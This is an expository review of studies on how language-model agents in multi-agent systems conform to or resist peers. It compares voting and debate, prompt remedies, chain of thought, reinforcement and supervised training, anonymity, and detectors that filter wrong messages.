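For questions with short answers, where every agent has the same information, having the agents answer separately and then vote is the better default. Voting matched or beat debate in nearly all of Ferreira's comparisons at a lower cost, and its advantage was largest among weak and mid-level models. It also prevents an adversarial agent from persuading the others, which limits its influence to its own vote. If the designer has measured the agents' accuracy on similar questions, weighting their votes accordingly can improve the group's accuracy slightly.

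Discussion is better than voting when agents hold different facts that the designer cannot put into one prompt. The agents should then state their facts before they recommend an answer, since ordinary conversation left most of Li's groups with the wrong answer. Discussion may also help when a lone agent can give a proof or calculation that the others can check. On the quiz questions Ferreira tested, one exchange brought nearly all the benefit, so further rounds need a specific reason.

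Voting also requires answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for most long texts. There is little evidence that debate improves such texts. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of 30 news articles, the scores of the best summaries barely changed between rounds.

If it is unclear whether a group should discuss or vote, a designer can test the group on questions with known answers. The designer records each agent's answer before the discussion, then compares a vote on those answers with the group's final answer to see whether discussion helped.

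## Can a model resist wrong peers and still learn from right ones?

A model that ignored its peers completely would score 100% on resistance in any test where the peers are always wrong. But its receptivity to correct peers would be zero, and it would be no more accurate than a model working alone. Hussain and Nielbo borrow the psychologist Richard Willis's 1965 distinction between independence, which means judging each claim on its merits, and simply refusing to change one's answer. A remedy for conformity has to be tested with both wrong peers and right ones, because the two behaviors look the same when the peers are always wrong.

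The earlier formula for unanimous peers who are as accurate as the model shows what to look for. With d as the share of questions on which only the peers are right, and an equal share on which only the model is right, contact with peers changes the model's accuracy by

d(R + U − 1)

A model that never yields has a resistance (R) of 1 and a receptivity (U) of 0, while one that always yields has R = 0 and U = 1. Neither gains anything from its peers. With such peers, a remedy helps only if it raises R + U.

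### Six remedies on two scales

Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies on their 23 models. Each test used four peers who were all wrong or all right, except for one dissenter in the first remedy. Zhu's team proposed the first two remedies, Weng's team proposed the next two, and Hussain and Nielbo wrote the last two. The last three columns give the change in resistance, followed by the change in receptivity, in percentage points compared with the same prompt without a remedy.

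| Remedy | What it changes in the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One of the four peers gives a wrong answer of its own | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question distillation | Focus on the question and the facts, and ignore how the others framed their answers | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered persona | You are a confident, independent expert who does not defer to others just because they agree | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
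| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits before answering | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | Change your answer only for a specific reason why the others are right and you are wrong | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step, then answer | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

With the first five remedies, nearly all the models had to answer immediately. All five remedies lowered receptivity on all three sets of questions. On the multiple-choice sets, whenever a remedy clearly raised resistance, it also clearly lowered receptivity. On MMLU, reflection raised resistance the most, but it lowered receptivity by almost two points for each point of resistance gained.

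Hussain and Nielbo plotted average resistance against average receptivity for the five quick remedies and the unaltered prompt. On each question set, the six points fell close to a downward-sloping line, which they call the resistance–receptivity frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. Six points are few, but the slope is also negative within 22 of the 23 individual models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets.

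Their explanation is that a model answering immediately has only its own inclination and the peers' claim to go on. Four wrong peers who each name a letter look the same to it as four right ones. An instruction can make the model lean further towards its own answer, but this makes it resist right peers as well as wrong ones.

Anchored reconsideration is the best test of this explanation, because Hussain and Nielbo wrote it to avoid a fixed bias for or against peers. It tells the model to change its answer whenever it finds a good reason, but on MMLU the model lost more than two points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gained. This isn't very surprising, because the peers gave no reasons and a model that must answer with a single letter has no room to work one out.

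The frontier is not a hard limit, though, because it is a line fitted through several results, and some will always lie above it. Question distillation lies one or two points above the line on all three sets. On MMLU, it reduced receptivity only slightly more than it increased resistance. A difference this small may be due to chance, and Hussain and Nielbo tried only one wording of each remedy. They also ran question distillation and reflection in a single pass, whereas the original versions used more turns.

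### When is it worth being more stubborn?

The formula gives a rough estimate of how moving along the line affects accuracy. On MMLU, R + U is about 1.34 with the unaltered prompt and 1.27 with reflection. If d is again 0.10, reflection cuts the gain from consulting equally accurate peers from the earlier 3.4 points to 2.7. Reflection, the remedy that raised resistance most, therefore leaves these models slightly less accurate in such a group than the unaltered prompt does.

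The answer changes if the peers are worse than the model. Among MMLU questions where one side is right and the other wrong, reflection helps if the peers are right on fewer than about 34%. On SimpleQA, where reflection increases resistance more than it reduces receptivity, the threshold is about 56%. A designer might therefore want reflection when expecting adversaries, but not when the agents are honest and competent.

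Qu and colleagues tested a different form of reflection on their four small models. After a model had seen its peers' responses and answered again, they asked it to look back over the conversation and revise if necessary. This reduced harmful revisions from 63.9% to 41.2% with six wrong peers, but it also reduced beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% with six right peers. These figures pool the trials with and without a titled peer. The extra step mostly sent the model back to its first answer, somewhat more often after a harmful revision than after a beneficial one.

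Qu and colleagues conclude that reflection just makes models more conservative. By the formula, however, it would have helped their models slightly, because it reduces the accuracy lost by consulting equally accurate peers from about 1.1 points to 0.8. Models like these would have been most accurate if they had ignored such peers altogether. Hussain and Nielbo's models, by contrast, gained accuracy from their peers' answers, so reducing the peers' influence made them less accurate.

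### Where reasoning helps in both directions

Reasoning first was the only remedy that raised both averages on MMLU, but neither increase was large enough to rule out chance. Hussain and Nielbo split the benchmark's 57 subjects into two groups. In 20 of them, including mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, a model can usually work out the answer from the question and general principles. The other 37, such as history, law and medicine, mostly require it to recall facts.

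| Subjects | Resistance, without and with reasoning | Receptivity, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers can be derived | 70.7% to 77.9% | 62.9% to 72.5% |
| Answers must be recalled | 76.3% to 77.1% | 57.9% to 56.7% |

In subjects where the answer can be derived, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the other subjects, neither changed by more than chance could explain. A derivation gives the model another basis for its answer besides its first inclination and the peers' claim. If the model calculates that the answer is C, it has a reason to reject peers who say B and to accept peers who say C.

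Deriving an answer helps only if the derivation is correct. The answers to GPQA's science questions can often be derived, but these models got only 36.9% of them right on their own, so many of their derivations must have been wrong. On GPQA, reasoning raised resistance to wrong peers by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity to right ones by 10, much like an instruction to stand firm. The result was similar on SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts that can't be derived.

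Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into two kinds after noticing the pattern, which makes it easier to find a difference that isn't there. To check the division, they used a rater who knew only the written criterion, and the rater sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. They also split the list of subjects in half and found the difference in each half. Both checks reuse the same models and questions, so a new set of questions would be a better test. The gain in receptivity is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

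A more basic problem is that the receptivity figure may not measure learning from peers. The researchers used each model's quick answers, given without reasoning, to determine which questions it got wrong. When a model later saw its peers' right answers, reasoned and corrected itself, it may have learned from them, or it may have solved the question as it would have without them. The study cannot separate the two because it never has the models reason without peers. The resistance figure has the same limitation. This need not matter to a designer who only wants right answers, but it weakens the evidence that reasoning makes a model a better judge of its peers.

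### Why studies of chain of thought disagree

Researchers call step-by-step reasoning before the final answer "chain of thought". Three other studies have tried it as a remedy, with apparently conflicting results.

Soffer and colleagues found the clearest benefit from reasoning, which cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. But the peers in their study were always wrong, so it tested only resistance, and a model that had simply become more stubborn would have produced the same figures. Many of the questions were also logic puzzles or science problems, which are well suited to reasoning.

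In Qu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning reduced harmful revisions under six wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, reasoning made models more receptive on derivable subjects. The timing of the reasoning may explain the difference. Qu's models reasoned before both answers, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's gave a quick first answer and reasoned only after the peers had responded.

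This matters for two reasons. First, if a model has already reasoned, its remaining errors are the ones that reasoning did not prevent, so reasoning again will correct few of them. Second, the first chain of thought stayed in the conversation. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model can then rely on its earlier argument, which helps it resist right peers as well as wrong ones. When all six peers were right, the models were more likely to keep a wrong first answer if they had reasoned.

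Gong and colleagues found no reliable benefit from reasoning. On HotpotQA, it made two receivers slightly less likely to give up a right answer after seeing a wrong draft and two others slightly more likely, but none of these changes was statistically significant. On MuSiQue, even the receiver that improved most gave up nearly half of the answers it could get right alone.

Soffer's and Qu's peers gave only an answer letter, so the model's own reasoning was the only argument in the prompt, whereas Gong's receivers read a draft with reasoning, quoted passages and a conclusion. A model that reasons after reading such a draft may just follow the draft's steps, and its reasoning adds information only to the extent that it is independent of what the peer wrote. The earlier examples in which receivers cited the right evidence and then adopted the wrong answer seem to be cases of this.

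The four studies suggest that reasoning usually protects right answers from peers who only assert theirs. It also helps to correct errors if the model can solve the problem and has not yet tried properly, but it is a poor defence against a well-argued mistake. Three of the studies used only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues included larger and newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and reasoning did not reliably protect those either. Only Hussain and Nielbo used GPQA, and stronger models might complete many of the derivations that theirs did not. Reasoning also requires extra text, and Soffer and colleagues warn that developers who limit it to save money may bring the group effects back without noticing.

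### Training a model among peers

Unlike an instruction, training changes the model itself. Song and colleagues also tried this, training five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from different sources than those in the KAIROS test.

One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Each training example contained the question, the other players' answers and their history, followed by the correct answer in a fixed format, without reasoning.

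The other method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in this study, and a program scores each one. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely in future, and answers below it become less likely. The size of the push for answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r)

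where r stands for the scores. If two of the eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets a push of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Nobody has to show the model how to treat its peers, since it keeps whatever habits lead to right answers.

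The next table averages the accuracy of the five models. For the two prompts, only accuracy with peers is shown.

| Method | Alone | With KAIROS peers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Prompt: be confident and independent | | 52.4% |
| Prompt: reflect and revise | | 48.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| GRPO, rewarded for an inner debate and a right answer | 62.2% | 57.4% |
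| GRPO, rewarded only for a right answer | 65.6% | 60.7% |

Reinforcement learning worked best in its simplest form, which rewarded the model for correct answers. Rewarding it for staging a debate between inner voices was less effective.

Song and colleagues report in their abstract that this training lowers robustness compared with the untrained models, but in their results they describe robustness as comparable. The averages support the second description, since peers lowered accuracy by about 4.8 points in the untrained models and about 4.9 in the best trained ones. Training made the models more accurate with or without peers, but it did not reduce this drop.

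Most of the improvement came from reasoning questions. With peers present, the best training raised accuracy on these from 42% to 59%, while accuracy on knowledge questions stayed at about 58%. The untrained models had to answer immediately, while the trained ones reasoned first, so the benefit may come as much from reasoning as from any new skill in handling peers. MMLU shows a similar split between subjects where answers can be derived and those where they must be recalled.

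Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect from the stubborn prompts, lowering resistance by 16.3 points and raising receptivity by 6.6. When Llama 3B was wrong and its peers offered the right answer, the trained model accepted it 94.5% of the time, up from 44.1% before training. But the trained models did worse when peers backed a plausible wrong option. They seem to have learned to pick whatever their peers endorsed. Training on answers alone may encourage this shortcut, because it rewards the right letter without requiring a reason.

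### What the training examples teach

A model can become good at a task and still be easy to sway if its training doesn't include people or agents who try to sway it. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 86.5% on logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard when it answered alone, whether or not the training prompts contained peers. When the test included peers, the version trained with peers scored 82.3% and the version trained without them scored 73.1%.

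Song and colleagues also tried training only on questions that a model had first answered wrongly, which made the models more fragile. One version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.5% on the logic puzzles when answering alone and 44.9% with peers. This may be because, in such a training set, a peer who agrees with the model's first answer is always wrong, so a model rewarded for being right could learn to abandon any answer that its peers support.

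Training of this kind may teach a model to distrust its peers so much that it misses real corrections. Peers in the KAIROS script, for example, are wrong far more often than live copies of a competent model would be. Song and colleagues did not test the trained models with live peers.

The effect of a model's size is also unsettled. In the first version of the study, training among peers made the larger models more robust and the 3-billion-parameter models less robust. The later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, instead reports that prompting helps the larger models, while carefully configured GRPO improves the accuracy and robustness of the smaller ones.

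For *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had models argue with each other and collected the branching dialogues. They used these to train a model to prefer replies that accept a claim when accepting it leads to the right answer, and replies that reject it when it does not. Training on only one of these behaviours made models worse at the other, the same trade-off seen with the prompts. Training on both improved resistance to misinformation and gave the best overall results on a mixed test. When a strong and a weak model debated without this training, the team's accuracy depended on which spoke first. With it, the strong model more consistently brought the weak one up to its own accuracy.

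That result suggests that training can lift a model above the frontier when its peers give arguments. Unlike a bare answer letter, an argument contains reasoning whose quality the model can learn to judge.

### Changing what the model sees

A designer can also change how agents exchange messages without changing the model. Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers, and that the system combine these answers before any discussion. The program has to store the first answers outside the conversation and count them, because asking the model to answer first is not enough. In Gong's study, receivers still followed wrong drafts after they had answered from their own evidence.

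If agents have to see each other's answers, the designer can hide who gave them. Soffer's figures allow an estimate of the effect. Labelled peers persuaded the model 12.2% of the time, averaged over majorities from its own group and from the other group, compared with 13.3% for peers without labels. When one peer gave the right answer and was labelled as belonging to the opposite group from the majority, the average was 13.3%, compared with 14.1% without labels.

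Hiding group labels would therefore not make these models less conformist on average, but it would stop an arbitrary label from deciding the outcome and prevent an attacker from gaining influence by claiming group membership or a credential. It may have no effect when peers send reasoned drafts, because removing the source from Gong's drafts made no measurable difference.

Anonymity can also make a model easier for wrong peers to sway. If a debate program hides authorship completely, a model can't tell which answer is its own. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma held on to an answer much more firmly when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own, which roughly offset its tendency to give contrary advice too much weight. Hiding authorship would remove the first bias but leave the second. Designers should test for this effect in the models they use, and should still pass on information about reliability,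 such as a peer's measured accuracy on similar questions.

A third option is for the system to check the peers' claims. Qu and colleagues propose that a model treat each peer's answer as a claim and look in the task for evidence for and against it, option by option. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool, such as a program that runs the code, to work better than the model's own reasoning, because the result does not depend on the model's ability to complete a derivation. Neither team has tested its proposal.

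The closest evidence comes from the warnings that Gong and colleagues attached to wrong drafts. Warnings that correctly located the error helped more than a general warning to be careful. The researchers used the answer key to locate the errors, so the results show how much a perfect checker could achieve. They also suggest that a checker should identify the specific error instead of giving only a general warning.

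### Removing suspect messages

A system can use a detector to delete messages that are probably wrong before the receiver reads them. This helps the receiver when the deleted message is wrong but removes useful information when it is right. Gong and colleagues measured both effects and worked out how reliable the detector has to be.

Suppose that removing a wrong message raises the receiver's accuracy by g points and that removing a right one lowers it by l points. Let π be the detector's precision, the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Removing a flagged message then changes accuracy on average by

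πg − (1 − π)l

This is positive only if

π > l/(l + g)

On BIRD, the database task, removing a wrong draft raised the score by 10.9 points (g), and removing a right one lowered it by 20.7 (l). The detector therefore needs a precision of at least 20.7/31.6, or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, g was only 1.7 points and l was about 25, so the required precision rises to about 94%.

These figures are easier to reach when the sender is wrong more often. On BIRD, 61% of the drafts were wrong, so a detector that flagged every draft would have a precision of 61% and fall just short. A detector that caught 80% of the wrong drafts could also flag nearly two thirds of the right ones before the removals did net harm. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where 13% of the drafts were wrong, a detector with the same catch rate would do net harm if it flagged even 1% of the right ones.

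| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that are wrong | 61% | 13% |
| Gain from removing a wrong draft | 10.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Precision needed | 66% | 94% |
| Right drafts it may flag, if it catches 80% of wrong ones | About 65% | Under 1% |
| Gain over all questions with a perfect detector | 6.7 points | 0.2 points |

The last row shows that even a perfect detector would raise accuracy on the second task by only 0.2 points, because the sender was usually right and its few errors did little harm. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on just 16 wrong drafts. Removing wrong drafts is most useful when the sender is often wrong and the receiver can do well without it, but in that situation a designer should first ask whether the receiver needs the sender at all.

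The calculation also assumes that the detector flags typical messages. A detector will probably find crude errors more easily than plausible ones, and a receiver may have rejected the crude ones anyway. Removing them would then gain less than g, and the detector would need higher precision.

Gong and colleagues also replaced the receiver with another model after removing a wrong draft. This added between 10.9 and 24.1 points, as much as removing the draft did on BIRD and far more on the other two tasks. Most of the difference between replacement models came from how accurate they were on their own. When a receiver fails on questions its peer got wrong, the peer's influence is often the smaller cause, and using a more capable receiver often helps more than removing wrong messages.
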